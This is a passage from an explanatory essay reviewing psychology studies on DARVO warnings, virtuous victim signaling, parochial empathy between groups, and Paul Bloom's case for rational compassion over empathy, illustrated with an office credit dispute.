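In their 2020 article, Harsey and Freyd also tested whether warning observers about DARVO changes their judgments. They gave 360 students statements from Sophia, who said that Jacob had sexually assaulted her at a party, and from Jacob, who responded with DARVO. About two thirds of the students also read a paragraph explaining what DARVO is. These students found Sophia more believable and Jacob less believable than the other students did. Among those who read the explanation, 58% wanted to punish Jacob and 5.4% wanted to punish Sophia, compared with 43.7% and 12.6% of the others.

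The warning clearly influenced students, but the experiment can't show whether it helped them distinguish true denials from false ones. In the story, Jacob was guilty, so anything that made students more suspicious of him also made them more accurate. If he had been innocent, the same warning might have led more students to punish him wrongly. Harsey and Freyd acknowledge that nobody knows whether innocent people often respond this way too.

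Suppose the colleague in the office dispute really did write most of the proposal. When the listener confronts him, he will probably deny taking credit for the friend's work, say that she isn't telling the truth, and complain that her story is damaging his reputation. A listener who has just learned about DARVO could recognize all three parts in his honest answer and take it as further proof of guilt.

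An experimenter could test whether the warning helps by writing some stories in which the accused is guilty and others in which he is innocent, and having him say the same things in both. The stories would need evidence that a careful reader could use to tell the guilty man from the innocent one. A useful warning would make people believe the guilty man less but have little effect on how much they believe the innocent one.

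### Who claims to be a victim?

An observer can also judge a one-sided account by asking what sort of person tends to give one. In *Signaling Virtuous Victimhood as Indicators of Dark Triad Personalities*, Ok, Qian and colleagues (2020) studied people who present themselves as both victims and morally good. In their first three studies, they found that presenting oneself this way can lead others to give resources without getting anything back. They also found that people who score high on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) present themselves this way more often.

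Even if manipulative people are more likely to claim to be victims, most people who make that claim may not be manipulative. Suppose 10% of people score high on these traits, and 40% of them claim to be victims, compared with 20% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 40 manipulative people and 180 others would make the claim, so fewer than one in five self-described victims would be manipulative. Some of those 40 would also be telling the truth, because manipulative people get robbed and cheated too.

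PsyPost's *New study suggests people with dark personalities weaponize victimhood to gain advantage* (2021) reports that the researchers "strongly caution against" assuming that everyone who signals virtuous victimhood has such traits. They claim only that the signals are effective and that some people use them dishonestly.

*The reputational consequences of victim signaling* (2025) reports four studies, with 1,430 people in total, in which observers generally thought less of people who publicly shared their suffering than of people in similar circumstances who didn't. The findings about particular traits were less consistent. In one study, observers were less likely to see a job candidate as entitled and Machiavellian if the candidate had signaled victimhood. Flusberg and colleagues found that an accused man did not seem more manipulative, narcissistic or callous for calling himself a victim.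 Observers may therefore respond to a genuine victim who speaks up with sympathy or suspicion, depending on the setting.

An accusation can give people who enjoy hurting others an excuse to attack the accused without feeling anything for the victim. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to virtuous victim signaling and exploitation of accusations* describes research in which sadism was linked to exploiting accusations against other people for personal satisfaction, but was unrelated to claiming victimhood.

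### How an honest account can mislead

A one-sided account can mislead even when the victim is honest. The friend could believe every word of her story and still leave out what the listener most needs to know. She remembers the evenings she spent on the proposal and knows that her name was missing from the final version, but she didn't see the colleague rewrite half of it and doesn't know that the manager had asked for a single author. She also had to guess at the colleague's motives, and by the time she tells the story, her guess may sound like fact.

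The listener is unlikely to notice these gaps, because nothing in the story marks them. Asking whether the friend is trustworthy won't reveal them, since she is. It would be more useful to ask how she knows what the colleague intended, and what he would say if he were in the room. The same is true when a user tells an AI system about a quarrel with someone who isn't there.

An accurate account can also mislead people about how much punishment is deserved. The burglar in the mock-jury experiments was guilty whether or not participants read his statement, but those who read it recommended shorter sentences and blamed his circumstances more for the crime. Even if the colleague stole the credit, the listener doesn't know whether he planned it for weeks or panicked on the day of the deadline. Someone who has heard only the friend's side has good reason to comfort her, and can do so without deciding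 what the colleague deserves.

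## Does empathy for one's own group feed hostility toward another?

So far, the listener has felt empathy for a friend. People also feel empathy for strangers who belong to the same nation, party or team. Suppose the friend works in sales and the colleague in engineering, and others in the office start to treat their quarrel as one between departments. A listener in sales might then turn against engineers who had nothing to do with the proposal.

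Some research on political violence suggests that empathy for one's own group may feed hostility toward another. Cohen, Montoya and Insko (2006) cite a finding that members of terrorist groups tend to be educated young men from caring families who grew up with concern for their communities. *Parochial empathy predicts reduced altruism and the endorsement of passive harm* (Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe, 2017) cites research on Israelis and Palestinians in which people with more empathic concern for their own community were more willing to endorse harm to the other side. But millions of people care about their communities and never attack anyone. The people who care most may also be those the conflict has hurt most, which would give them another reason to be hostile.

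The experiments provide only patchy evidence that empathy for one's own group makes people hostile toward another. They show more clearly that people often lack empathy for the other group and sometimes enjoy its misfortunes.

### Two ways for the gap to grow

Psychologists call the group a person belongs to the in-group and the other group the out-group. Parochial empathy is a person's empathy for the in-group minus their empathy for the out-group. If someone who works in sales has an empathy score of 80 out of 100 for people in sales and 60 for engineers, their parochial empathy is 20.

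That score could rise to 30 because the listener came to feel more for people in sales (90 and 60) or less for engineers (80 and 50). Only in the second case has the listener become colder toward engineers. Whether the listener in the first case will treat engineers any worse is an open question, and the score doesn't measure that.

Researchers who study the evolution of conflict similarly distinguish "in-group love" from "out-group hate". *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) describes a hypothesis, going back to Darwin, that the two evolved together. Even if they did, a person could have plenty of one and little of the other.

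### Americans and Arabs, Hungarians and refugees, Greeks and Germans

Bruneau and colleagues expected empathy for the out-group to make people help it, and empathy for the in-group to make them hold back. They predicted that in-group empathy would lead to passive harm more than to attacks, since earlier research tied active harm to anger. Passive harm means withholding help or preventing others from easing the out-group's suffering.

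Of the 100 Americans recruited online for the first study, 84 passed the attention checks and were included. Participants believed they were on a team of English speakers competing against a team of Arabic speakers at problem-solving. They read about good and bad things that had happened to eight people on each team, such as coming down with a serious illness, and rated how good and how bad each event made them feel. Empathy here meant feeling good about someone's good fortune and bad about their misfortune, which is broader than the compassion that most studies of empathy and aggression measure.

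Participants could then solve up to 20 extra problems, each of which earned ten cents for the Arab Red Crescent Society. A week later, 68 of them said what percentage of US visas should go to Arabs and to each of four other groups. They also divided a bonus between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen.

On average, participants felt only slightly more empathy for Americans (80.7 out of 100) than for Arabs (78.3). But those with a larger gap in favor of Americans tended to do less for Arabs on all three measures, with correlations of at least 0.24 in size. With so few participants, the true correlation behind a result of 0.24 could be close to zero or above 0.4.

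The second and third studies, on Hungarians' responses to refugees and Greeks' responses to Germans, also measured trait empathic concern, so the researchers could check whether the results merely reflected how compassionate people are in general. Bruneau and colleagues report that in-group and out-group empathy had significant, independent and opposite effects in every sample, even after adjusting for trait empathic concern. People who felt more for the out-group treated it better, but among those who felt equally for it, people who felt more for their own group treated it worse.

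The outcomes are mild compared with the hot sauce or a prison sentence. Declining to solve puzzles for a charity isn't aggression on the usual definition, because it requires no intention to harm. Dividing the bonus is even harder to interpret, because participants could give more to the Boston victims only by giving less to the victims of drone strikes. An uneven split may show only partiality, as when participants moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list. The visa question is a better test, since Americans weren't competing for the visas.

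### Why the regression doesn't show that in-group empathy does harm

The researchers measured empathy but did not change it, so their correlations don't establish what empathy bias causes, although Pacific Standard's *The Many Sides of Empathy* introduced the research as a study of what it "might cause". Someone who already dislikes Arabs may feel less empathy for them as a result. Someone who strongly identifies as American may feel more empathy for Americans and give less to Arabs, without the empathy affecting the giving. Waiting a week to ask about visas doesn't rule out either possibility, because people's dislikes and loyalties last longer than that.

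The claim that in-group empathy has its own effect has a less obvious problem. Suppose three Americans differ in how strongly they react to anybody's news.

| Person | Empathy for Americans | Empathy for Arabs | Problems solved for the Arab charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Ben | 90 | 70 | 5 |
| Carl | 70 | 70 | 10 |

Ann reacts strongly to everyone and Carl reacts mildly to everyone. Ben reacts strongly to most people but is cool toward Arabs. He solves fewer problems only because of this coolness, not because of his feeling for Americans.

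A regression estimates the effect of changing one kind of empathy while the other stays the same. Ben and Carl feel equally for Arabs, but Ben feels more for Americans and gives less, so in-group empathy seems to reduce giving. With these three people, the regression would produce equal and opposite effects for in-group and out-group empathy. Bruneau and colleagues predicted this pattern, but in this example nobody gave less because they cared about Americans. The in-group rating matters only because it shows that 70 is a low score for Ben and a normal one for Carl.

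Adjusting for trait empathic concern probably doesn't fully solve the problem, because the questionnaire likely captures only roughly how strongly each person reacts to events like these. Some people also push sliders further than others, which a questionnaire about compassion isn't designed to measure. The results are compatible with harm from in-group empathy, but they would look much the same if all the harm came from coolness toward the out-group.

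### Imagining how one's own side feels

An experimenter can get around this by inducing empathy for one group at a time. Cohen (2008) did so in two experiments at the University of North Carolina, reported in *The Effects of Empathy on Intergroup Conflict and Aggression*.

The first used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both compete than if both cooperate. Cooperating is risky because the other side can exploit it. Cohen's version added a third choice, withdrawal, which guaranteed both sides a middling payoff. In a single round, competing suggests greed, and withdrawing suggests distrust or a wish for equal payoffs.

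The 356 students (243 women and 113 men) believed they belonged to three-person groups. They sat in separate rooms and never met. Before voting on their group's choice, they spent about ten minutes on a writing exercise. Some imagined how the members of their own group felt about the game, some imagined how the other group felt, and some tried to stay objective.

Imagining their own group's feelings made students cooperate less only if they were prone to guilt, which a questionnaire measured by asking how they would react after, for example, making fun of an absent friend. Students with average or low scores showed no effect. The effect among guilt-prone students was barely significant (p = 0.049), but Cohen had predicted it because the 2006 article reported the same result from an earlier experiment. Her explanation is that guilt-prone people want to do the right thing, and group members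 tend to think that means doing whatever is best for the group. If so, the people who cooperate less after empathizing with their own group may be unusually conscientious.

But less cooperation isn't necessarily hostility. A guilt-prone student who withdrew kept their group from being exploited and left the other side with the same payoff. Cohen found no sign that imagining the in-group's feelings made students choose competition over withdrawal. She concludes that these norms discourage putting one's own group at risk.

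Imagining the other group's feelings had a more hopeful effect, but again only for some people, making men more cooperative but not women. Cohen's figures imply that men's odds of cooperating were about 3.6 times as high as when they stayed objective, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 12. After she accounted for trait empathic concern, the sex difference disappeared, and the exercise helped people who were low in concern. Those high in concern may already have been thinking about the other group. But among men low in concern who did not cooperate, the exercise made competing more likely than withdrawing, so it seems to have increased trust in some of these men and greed in others.

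### When the other side strikes first

Cohen's second experiment used hot sauce, and this time the other group appeared to have behaved aggressively. The 288 students worked in groups of three men or three women. Each group competed against another to think of uses for a paperclip, and the experimenter told each that it had won, so that it might expect the other to resent losing. After tasting the sauce, students did a writing exercise like the one in the first experiment. The experimenter then showed each group a cup with 48 grams of sauce and said that the other group had chosen this amount for each member to eat. The group decided together how much to give in return. Cohen excluded three groups that didn't believe the story, which left 93.

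| Experiment | Whose feelings students imagined | Who behaved differently | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Own group's | Guilt-prone students | Cooperated less |
| Game | Other group's | Students low in empathic concern | Cooperated more |
| Hot sauce | Own group's | Groups of women | Gave more sauce |
| Hot sauce | Other group's | Groups that found the sauce painless | Gave less sauce |
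| Hot sauce | Other group's | Groups that found it extremely painful | Gave more sauce (p = 0.07) |

The result for women is the strongest evidence in either experiment that in-group empathy leads to aggression (p = 0.005). One woman who had imagined her own group's feelings said the group had decided to "fight back", and it gave 112 grams. A group of women who had stayed objective gave 20 grams because they had decided to be nice.

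Men who had imagined their own group's feelings gave no more sauce than other men. Cohen suggests that women may be more oriented toward their own group or more inclined to think of morality as caring for people. Either is possible, but she had not predicted the difference. The sauce was also a poor measure of aggression for men, who liked it and didn't think it would hurt much. Men who had stayed objective gave 84 grams on average, far more than they had supposedly been assigned, but some of them may have thought of it as a generous helping.

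The women may have been aggressive because they were angry for themselves, like the participants whom O'Mara and colleagues excluded unfairly, rather than because they empathized with the in-group. Each participant belonged to the in-group and expected to eat 48 grams of sauce too, so a woman who imagined how her group would feel on receiving it was partly imagining her own discomfort. Cohen's design doesn't separate a participant's anger for herself from her anger on behalf of the other two women. An experimenter could separate them by exempting the participant from eating any sauce.

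Cohen also compared students who imagined their own group's feelings with everyone else combined, including those who had imagined the other group's feelings. If thinking about the other group made women gentler, the in-group exercise would look harmful even if it had no effect. This problem doesn't apply to the 2006 experiment on guilt-prone people, which used a separate control group. In both 2008 experiments, Cohen checked that students had written about the right group's feelings, but this doesn't show that they felt compassion for that group.

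The effect of in-group empathy depended on guilt-proneness in the game but not in the hot sauce experiment, and on gender in the hot sauce experiment but not in the game. Cohen tentatively suggests that group discussion overrides individual personality, since students voted alone in the first experiment and decided together in the second. Some of these results may also be due to chance, because the hot sauce experiment had only about 15 groups for each combination of gender and exercise.

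Based on the last row of the table, Cohen warns that empathy for an out-group can backfire if that group has been hostile. Groups that thought the sauce would be very painful presumably felt more provoked by receiving it, and they seemed to retaliate more after imagining the other side's feelings. But the increase was not quite significant, and every group received the same provocation, so the experiment can't show what effect provocation has. Cohen acknowledges that she didn't test this directly.

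The exercise may have caused the retaliation. It asked students to imagine how the other group felt while that group decided how much sauce to give them, which encourages students to picture opponents plotting. Cohen cites research by Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, who found that taking another group's perspective leads people to expect more selfishness from it and to behave more selfishly in turn. But she also describes an experiment by Batson and Ahmad in which women who had come to feel empathy for another player were more likely to cooperate with that player, even after learning that the player had competed against them. That dispute was between two individuals, and groups are generally more aggressive, so empathy might be more likely to last after a provocation by one person than by a rival group.

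### Pleasure at a rival's misfortune

Regression and Cohen's exercises can't show whether people ordinarily feel unusually warm toward their own side or unusually cold toward the other, because that requires a comparison with people who belong to neither. In *Their pain gives us pleasure*, Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014) assigned participants to new teams, so that nobody could have old grudges or stereotypes. When the teams competed, participants felt less empathy for members of the other team and were more inclined to enjoy their misfortunes and resent their good luck. These events had nothing to do with the competition. For example, a participant might be pleased that a member of the other team had stepped in dog mess.

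In a second experiment, Cikara and colleagues added people who were on neither team, as a baseline for how participants felt about each team. They concluded that antipathy toward the out-group explained the gap in empathy between the teams better than any extraordinary empathy for the in-group.

The gap remained when participants learned that the other team had fallen behind, and even when their own team had already won. Someone who was hostile only to protect their own side should have become less hostile at that point. The researchers reduced the gap by using diagrams of social networks to make the teams look less like unified groups. So it may help if people in sales stop thinking of "the engineers" as a single group.

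Kawai and Kawamura (2023) used a similar procedure with 52 Japanese students, assigning each to the Tigers or the Dragons. They analyzed the 38 who remembered their team and understood that the teams were competing. The averages below combine events with an obvious cause, such as oversleeping after forgetting to set an alarm, and events without one. Ratings ran from 0 to 10.

| Feeling | Toward own team | Toward other team |
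|---|---|---|
| Good about their good fortune | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Bad about their misfortune | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Bad about their good fortune | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Good about their misfortune | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Students had more ill will toward the other team, but they still felt sorrier about its misfortunes than pleased by them. Kawai and Kawamura suggest that a bias of this size may be too weak to cause real conflicts. They also found the gap in empathy whether or not the cause of an event was obvious. If the gap arose only because people assume that rivals bring their troubles on themselves, stating the cause should have narrowed it.

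People who enjoy others' misfortunes may also be more willing to cause them. Cikara and colleagues cite a study in which people who took more pleasure in a rival's injury were also more disappointed to learn that it wasn't serious. In brain-scanning research, people who showed more activity in reward-related regions while watching rivals suffer were more willing to harm fans of the rival team and less willing to relieve their pain. These findings are also correlations, but pleasure in a rival's suffering is much closer to harm than love for one's own team is.

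The finding that the gap comes mostly from antipathy is compatible with Bruneau and colleagues' finding that in-group empathy has an independent effect. Cikara's comparison describes the average participant, while Bruneau's regression describes differences between participants. Most people could feel no more empathy for teammates than for neutral strangers, even if the few who did were also the most hostile toward the other group. New teams may also differ from nations. Their members haven't seen teammates die, and shared suffering might create a kind of in-group empathy that a short online competition can't.

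### Do empathic people draw sharper lines between groups?

*Empathy During Crises* reports that more empathic Germans felt closer to everyone and made less of a distinction between Germans and foreigners. If empathy naturally flowed to one's own side, they should have made a sharper distinction. Participants overall felt closest to other Germans (4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7), then to Ukrainians (3.45) and then to Syrians (3.02). *The negative impact of xenophobia on compassion with suffering out-group members* reaches the compatible conclusion that trait empathy weakens the link between xenophobia and a lack of compassion for outsiders.

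Both results concern closeness and compassion, not behavior, and neither rules out Cohen's finding that some people become less cooperative when they think about their own group's feelings. A generally empathic person may feel a lot of sympathy for Syrians on an ordinary day but much less after an attack on Germans. Still, these results count against the idea that being an empathic person makes someone parochial.

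People often think that political opponents, unlike foreigners, hold immoral views. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* attributes differences in empathy between liberals and conservatives to their moral judgments of the people they were asked about. In one of its studies, with more than 1,300 participants, empathy depended on whether the other person shared the participant's politics. The title implies that political empathy varies with ideology, but in this study the overall test of whether the gap in empathy between allies and opponents differed for liberals and conservatives fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

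If moral judgment explains the gap, telling partisans to be more empathic may not do much, because they would first have to stop thinking of their opponents as immoral. This resembles Breithaupt's view that people choose a side before they empathize. But people may also judge opponents immoral because they lack empathy for them, and asking about both at once can't show which comes first.

### Reducing the gap by caring less

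Parochial empathy is the difference between empathy for the in-group and empathy for the out-group, so an intervention can reduce it without increasing empathy for the out-group. That seems to have happened in *Minding the Gap* (Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe, 2015). Participants joined one of two teams, the Eagles or the Rattlers, which were competing for a small cash prize. They then read about good and bad events in the lives of people on both teams. Some read only the event, while others first read a few sentences about the person. Bryan, for example, is about to become a father and is rushing to finish a project when his computer crashes.

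In the first experiment, which used data from 322 people, these descriptions cut the average gap from 11.3 to 4.5 points out of 100.

| Events and text | Empathy for own team | Empathy for other team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, event only | 67.8 | 55.4 | 12.4 |
| Mild, with description | 57.7 | 52.5 | 5.2 |
| Extreme, event only | 77.5 | 67.5 | 10.0 |
| Extreme, with description | 73.9 | 70.2 | 3.7 |
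| Second experiment, mild, event only | 65.8 | 54.0 | 11.8 |
| Second experiment, mild, with description | 59.7 | 55.2 | 4.5 |

For mild events in the first experiment, the descriptions lowered empathy for both teams, and the gap narrowed because empathy for the participant's own team fell by 10 points. In the other two comparisons, empathy for the other team rose by only one to three points, while empathy for the participant's own team fell by four to six. Bruneau and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions worked by reducing parochialism rather than by stimulating empathy.

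They hadn't expected the stories to reduce empathy overall. When they removed the teams, people still reacted less to events that came with a description. They attribute this to the description putting the event in the context of a whole life. Losing five dollars sounds worse when it is all we know about someone than when we also know they have a good job and a baby on the way.

The second experiment tested whether descriptions make people pay less attention to teams. In a surprise memory test at the end, some participants had to recall each person's team and others had to recall what had happened to that person. Bruneau and colleagues conclude that descriptions interfered with people's memory of who was on which team. A third experiment compared descriptions of people's thoughts and hopes with descriptions of physical details. The gap between empathy for one's own team and empathy for the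 other team was 4.3 points with thoughts and hopes and 7.8 with physical details. When participants read about thoughts and hopes, their empathy was about two points higher for the other team and about one point lower for their own.

Whether a smaller gap of this kind reduces harm depends on what causes the harm. If too much feeling for the in-group makes people hostile, lowering it should help. If the cause is coldness toward the out-group, people who feel less for their own side and about the same for the other will have a smaller gap without being any kinder to rivals. The first experiment can't be used to decide between these explanations, because it measured how people felt about the two teams and not how they treated them.

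### Should interventions raise the deficit or lower the surplus?

The case for raising empathy for the out-group is stronger than the case for lowering it for the in-group. In the regressions, empathy for the out-group was associated with better treatment of that group, and Cikara's neutral comparison suggests that most of the gap comes from coldness toward the out-group. Lowering empathy for the in-group would weaken one reason people help their own communities, and it would be a strange thing to ask of people who are grieving.

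Cohen describes encouraging research by Malhotra and Liyanage in Sri Lanka, where Tamil and Sinhalese high school students attended a four-day peace workshop during a civil war that had lasted more than 20 years. A year later, those who attended were more likely than students who hadn't to report empathy for the other group and to donate to a charity that helped it. Most had had no contact with the other group since the workshop. Cohen classes the study as correlational, so the students who attended may have been more sympathetic to begin with.

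*Empathy increases warmth toward Syrian and Afghans, but not Ukrainians* describes an experiment in Türkiye in which researchers randomly assigned some participants to take the perspective of people in economic hardship. This increased warmth toward Syrian and Afghan refugees, but not Ukrainian refugees. However, people can feel warmer toward refugees without doing anything for them.

Empathy for an out-group is probably hardest to raise in the people whose empathy matters most, those who already dislike the group. Gubler and colleagues tested media messages that humanized an out-group in two online experiments with 5,800 and 2,200 people from one US state. The messages had less effect on people who already disliked the group. *Replication of Changing Hearts and Minds?* (2024) reanalyzed the first experiment and found the same result.

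In two experiments, *Empathy-motivated helping* (2006) found that empathy had a stronger effect on people's intentions to help members of their own group than members of another. The first experiment involved people from different cultures, and the second used groups created in the laboratory. People who feel equal empathy for both groups might therefore still be more willing to help their own.

Lowering in-group empathy would make more sense if further experiments confirmed what Cohen found among groups of women. Even then, it might be possible to change how people act on their empathy without reducing it. Cohen's guilt-prone students seem to have become less cooperative because they believed loyalty to their group required it. A respected member of the group might change that belief by arguing that cooperation would benefit everyone.

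A manager could try to calm the office feud by telling sales staff not to get so upset about the friend's lost bonus. They would probably resent it, and the engineers would be no better off. Letting sales staff hear what the dispute has been like for particular engineers seems more promising. Mock jurors who read the burglar's statement felt more for him and no less for his victim, and there is no obvious reason sales staff would have to give up their sympathy for the friend either. But if the engineers have already retaliated, sales staff may need an apology or an explanation first, since imagining how opponents feel could easily turn into imagining what they will do next.

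## Would compassion or detachment be a better guide?

Letting sales staff hear the engineers' side of the feud is a way to spread empathy more evenly. Paul Bloom thinks people should instead stop relying on empathy when they make moral decisions. By empathy he means sharing other people's emotions. He does not object to understanding people or caring about them, and he recommends a calmer concern for others that he calls rational compassion.

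### Bloom's argument

Bloom has made his case in essays, talks and a 2016 book. It has three premises.

1. Empathy works like a spotlight. It picks out one or two people at a time, usually people who are close to us, resemble us or attract us.
2. People who want violence can point the spotlight at a victim. Those who feel the victim's pain then want to strike at the people they blame for it.
3. Compassion means caring about people without sharing their suffering. It also moves us to help, it doesn't need a single target, and we can direct it by reasoning about consequences.

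From these, Bloom (2017), in *Empathy and Its Discontents*, concludes that compassion is "a better prod to moral action".

In support of the first premise, Bloom (2017), in *Is empathy overrated?*, describes the case of Willie Horton, a convicted murderer who raped a woman in 1987 while on temporary release from a Massachusetts prison. People felt for Horton's victims and came to see the release program as a humiliating mistake. But a report at the time found that reoffending had dropped in the 15 years after the program began, and that prisoners who took part were less likely to commit another crime. If the program prevented attacks, nobody could know whom it had saved, let alone feel what they felt. (The report is weak evidence that it did, since prisons presumably released the people they trusted most.)

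In *The Dark Side of Empathy*, Bloom (2015) thinks it is no accident that so many American criminal statutes, such as Megan's Law, are named after dead girls. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), he adds that stories about the rape of white women typically motivated lynchings in the American South. He also describes an experiment in which participants read about an imaginary atrocity in Egypt or Kenya, where kidnappers had tortured and killed journalists, and then chose how the American government should respond, from doing nothing to launching a ground invasion. More empathic participants favored more aggressive responses. As Bloom describes it, the experiment measured participants' empathy but did not manipulate it, so the result is correlational.

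The philosopher Jesse Prinz had already attacked empathy on similar grounds in *Against Empathy* (2011), arguing that people can make moral judgments without it and that its biases make it potentially harmful. In a later reply to Bloom, Prinz writes that when someone threatens a fellow citizen, empathy incites us to support aggressive reprisals. He doubts we can correct this by feeling for the enemy too, which he considers about as easy as "cultivating comfort on a bed of nails". But he doesn't share Bloom's enthusiasm for compassion, and argues that the fight for justice needs anger.

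### Is compassion any safer?

Much of the research on harm from empathy measured compassion, because it asked participants to rate how tender, sympathetic or sorry they felt. These ratings don't show whether participants also felt the victim's pain. If the studies show that feeling for a victim leads to harm, they count against compassion, which Bloom recommends, at least as much as against empathy.

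In the talk that Carnegie Council published, Bloom uses the participants in Batson's research who moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list as an example of people whom empathy led astray. But Batson studies empathic concern, which Prinz (2011) suggests would be better called "concern" because it focuses on the other person's welfare.

Bloom could reply that imagining a victim's feelings probably makes people both share those feelings and care about the victim. The sharing might then cause the aggression even when researchers measured only the caring. To test this, an experimenter would have to increase compassion without increasing emotional sharing.

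It seems possible to feel compassion for people without sharing their pain. Bloom's 2014 essay *Against Empathy* describes work by the neuroscientist Tania Singer with Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk. When Ricard meditated on compassion for suffering people, brain scans didn't show the activity that normally appears when people think about others' pain. When he tried to share their suffering, the activity appeared, and he soon felt exhausted. Singer's team also trained other people. Those who practiced sharing suffering felt worse, while those who practiced compassion felt better and behaved more altruistically in her tests. But this research concerns helping and burnout, and doesn't show whether people who feel compassion without shared pain are less willing to hurt someone for a victim's sake.

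The answer probably depends on how empathy leads to hostility. If Adam Smith was right that we come to share a victim's resentment, people who stop sharing the victim's feelings should become less hostile. But harm done to protect someone comes from compassion itself, so a person could still sabotage the colleague's application out of calm, warm concern for the friend.

### Compassion for the accused

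Bloom's best answer is that reasoned compassion extends beyond the victim. In *Is empathy overrated?*, he lists people who deserve our concern, including victims of sexual assault and people falsely accused of it. We can't feel what all of them feel, he writes, but we can value all their lives and give them weight in our decisions. In an interview, Kelly Sarabyn asked him about a rule that people should empathize with anyone they plan to use violence against. Bloom answered that people deciding on a war take the suffering of the soldiers and the children into account without really empathizing with them.

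By this standard, a listener who cares about the friend should also consider what a rumor would do to the colleague. That would discourage harming the colleague, whether to protect the friend or to take revenge. But the improvement comes from impartiality, which people might also achieve through empathy, by imagining the friend's feelings and then the colleague's. Gregory Peterson, in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, defends empathy as a virtue but accepts that it sometimes contributes to unfair behavior. With either compassion or empathy, the main difficulty is extending goodwill to someone who seems to have behaved badly.

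McCall and colleagues' study offers some evidence on whether compassionate people manage it. It compared 18 experienced Tibetan Buddhist meditators, each of whom had spent at least three years in a full-time retreat, with 15 people of similar age who didn't meditate. One of the games had the same payoffs as the one with Mark and Rick, but participants could punish and compensate in the same round. The published estimates imply these averages when the first player gave away only 10 of 100 units.

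| Units spent | Meditators | Non-meditators |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing the unfair player | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Compensating the other player | 12.4 | 6.6 |

The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they punished. The meditators compensated more, but the difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. It would have narrowly missed significance in the usual two-sided test. Each unit was worth only one cent, so nobody gave up much.

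The meditators reported less anger than the others, both as victims and as observers of unfair treatment, although they judged the splits just as unfair. McCall and colleagues suggest that the meditators punished to uphold fairness rather than to get revenge. That would fit the advice of the Confucian philosopher Xunzi, who, according to *How Anger Goes Wrong*, said we should learn to punish crime without anger.

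However, a calm punishment harms the accused as much as an angry one, and the meditators were lenient only toward players who had wronged them personally. Bloom doesn't oppose all punishment, and the players had certainly been greedy, so this doesn't refute him. But it gives little reason to expect that a compassionate observer will punish the person who hurt a victim less.

The study also doesn't show that meditation changed anyone. People who choose to go on a three-year retreat may already have been unusually calm or generous, or cared less about money. Anyone who found the retreat maddening could have left, which would make the remaining meditators look calm even if meditating had no effect. The two groups had similar ages and IQs, but that doesn't rule out any of these differences. McCall and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to experiments with short training, but in the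 one by Weng and colleagues, compassion training had no significant effect on punishment.

Klimecki, Vuilleumier and Sander, in *The Impact of Emotions and Empathy-Related Traits on Punishment Behavior* (2016), studied 40 men, mostly students, who hadn't devoted their lives to compassion. Each played a game with two others who were secretly working with the researchers. In the first half, one of these players shared generously, while the other kept nearly all the money and sent messages such as "You are annoying." In the second half, the participant controlled the payoffs and the messages, and being generous cost him almost nothing. Then, knowing that both players disliked spicy food, he decided how much chocolate sauce and wasabi each would get.

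| Trait, from a questionnaire | Treatment of the unfair player in the game | Food for the unfair player |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | Kinder messages (0.39) and more generous payoffs (0.32) | No significant relation |
| Empathic concern | No relation | More chocolate sauce (0.46) |
| Personal distress | Ruder messages (at least 0.37) | No significant relation |

The results are correlational. Klimecki and colleagues conclude that empathic concern, like perspective taking, predicted less punishment. Their evidence for concern is that men who scored high on it gave the unfair player more chocolate sauce, but these men paid him no more than other men did and insulted him just as much.

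Men who scored higher on personal distress were ruder even to the player who had been fair, which seems to favor Bloom. But the questionnaire measures whether people get scared in tense situations, which is different from feeling someone else's pain. There were also about two dozen possible correlations between these traits and the men's behavior, enough for one to be significant by chance alone.

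Only one part of the study was designed to change how participants felt about the other players. Before the game, some of the men focused on the others' good qualities and the rest on the others' appearance, but this made no significant difference to how the men behaved later. Perhaps goodwill built up in advance doesn't last after an insult. Since the unfair player had wronged the participants themselves, the study can't show how they would have treated someone who wronged a friend.

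### Feeling for the person who might get hurt

Bloom also argues that a lack of empathy doesn't make people violent. He cites *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Vachon and colleagues, which found that empathy accounts for only about 1% of the variation in aggression, a correlation of about −0.1. If both traits follow a normal curve, about 53% of people with below-average empathy are above average in aggression, compared with 47% of people with above-average empathy. So an empathy test would be useless for picking out violent people. But Bloom exaggerated when he told his Carnegie Council audience that there is "no connection at all".

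A weak average link could also hide strong effects in opposite directions. Empathy for someone might make people less willing to hurt that person and more willing to hurt that person's enemies. Questionnaires about empathy and aggression in general would not separate these effects.

An experiment on athletes isolates the first of these effects. In *Empathy Inhibits Aggression in Competition*, Stanger, Kavussanu and colleagues (2016) had 80 students who played team sports compete in a reaction-time test. The winner of each round gave the loser an electric shock, choosing its strength from 1 to 10. The opponent didn't exist, but participants received real shocks when they lost. The researchers told half the participants to imagine how the opponent felt about the shocks, and the other half to stay "objective and detached". The table compares the first shock they chose, before they had received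 any, with the hot sauce that participants gave in Buffone and Poulin's second study.

| Whose feelings participants imagined | Who would be hurt | Harm when imagining | Harm when objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scared student's | The student's competitor | 4.70 (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.57 |
| The opponent's | The opponent | 3.38 (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.45 |

These results are compatible because the participants were empathizing with different people. Someone who feels for the person who will get the shock has a reason to choose a weaker one, while someone who feels for a student in need has a reason to hinder that student's rival.

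Detachment also has opposite effects, with participants who stayed objective about the scared student doing less harm and athletes who stayed objective about their opponent doing more. Trying to stay objective lowers concern below its ordinary level, so detachment may have made the athletes harsher than usual. If so, a listener who decides to feel nothing for anyone in the office dispute might be less tempted to avenge the friend, but would also have less reason to spare the colleague.

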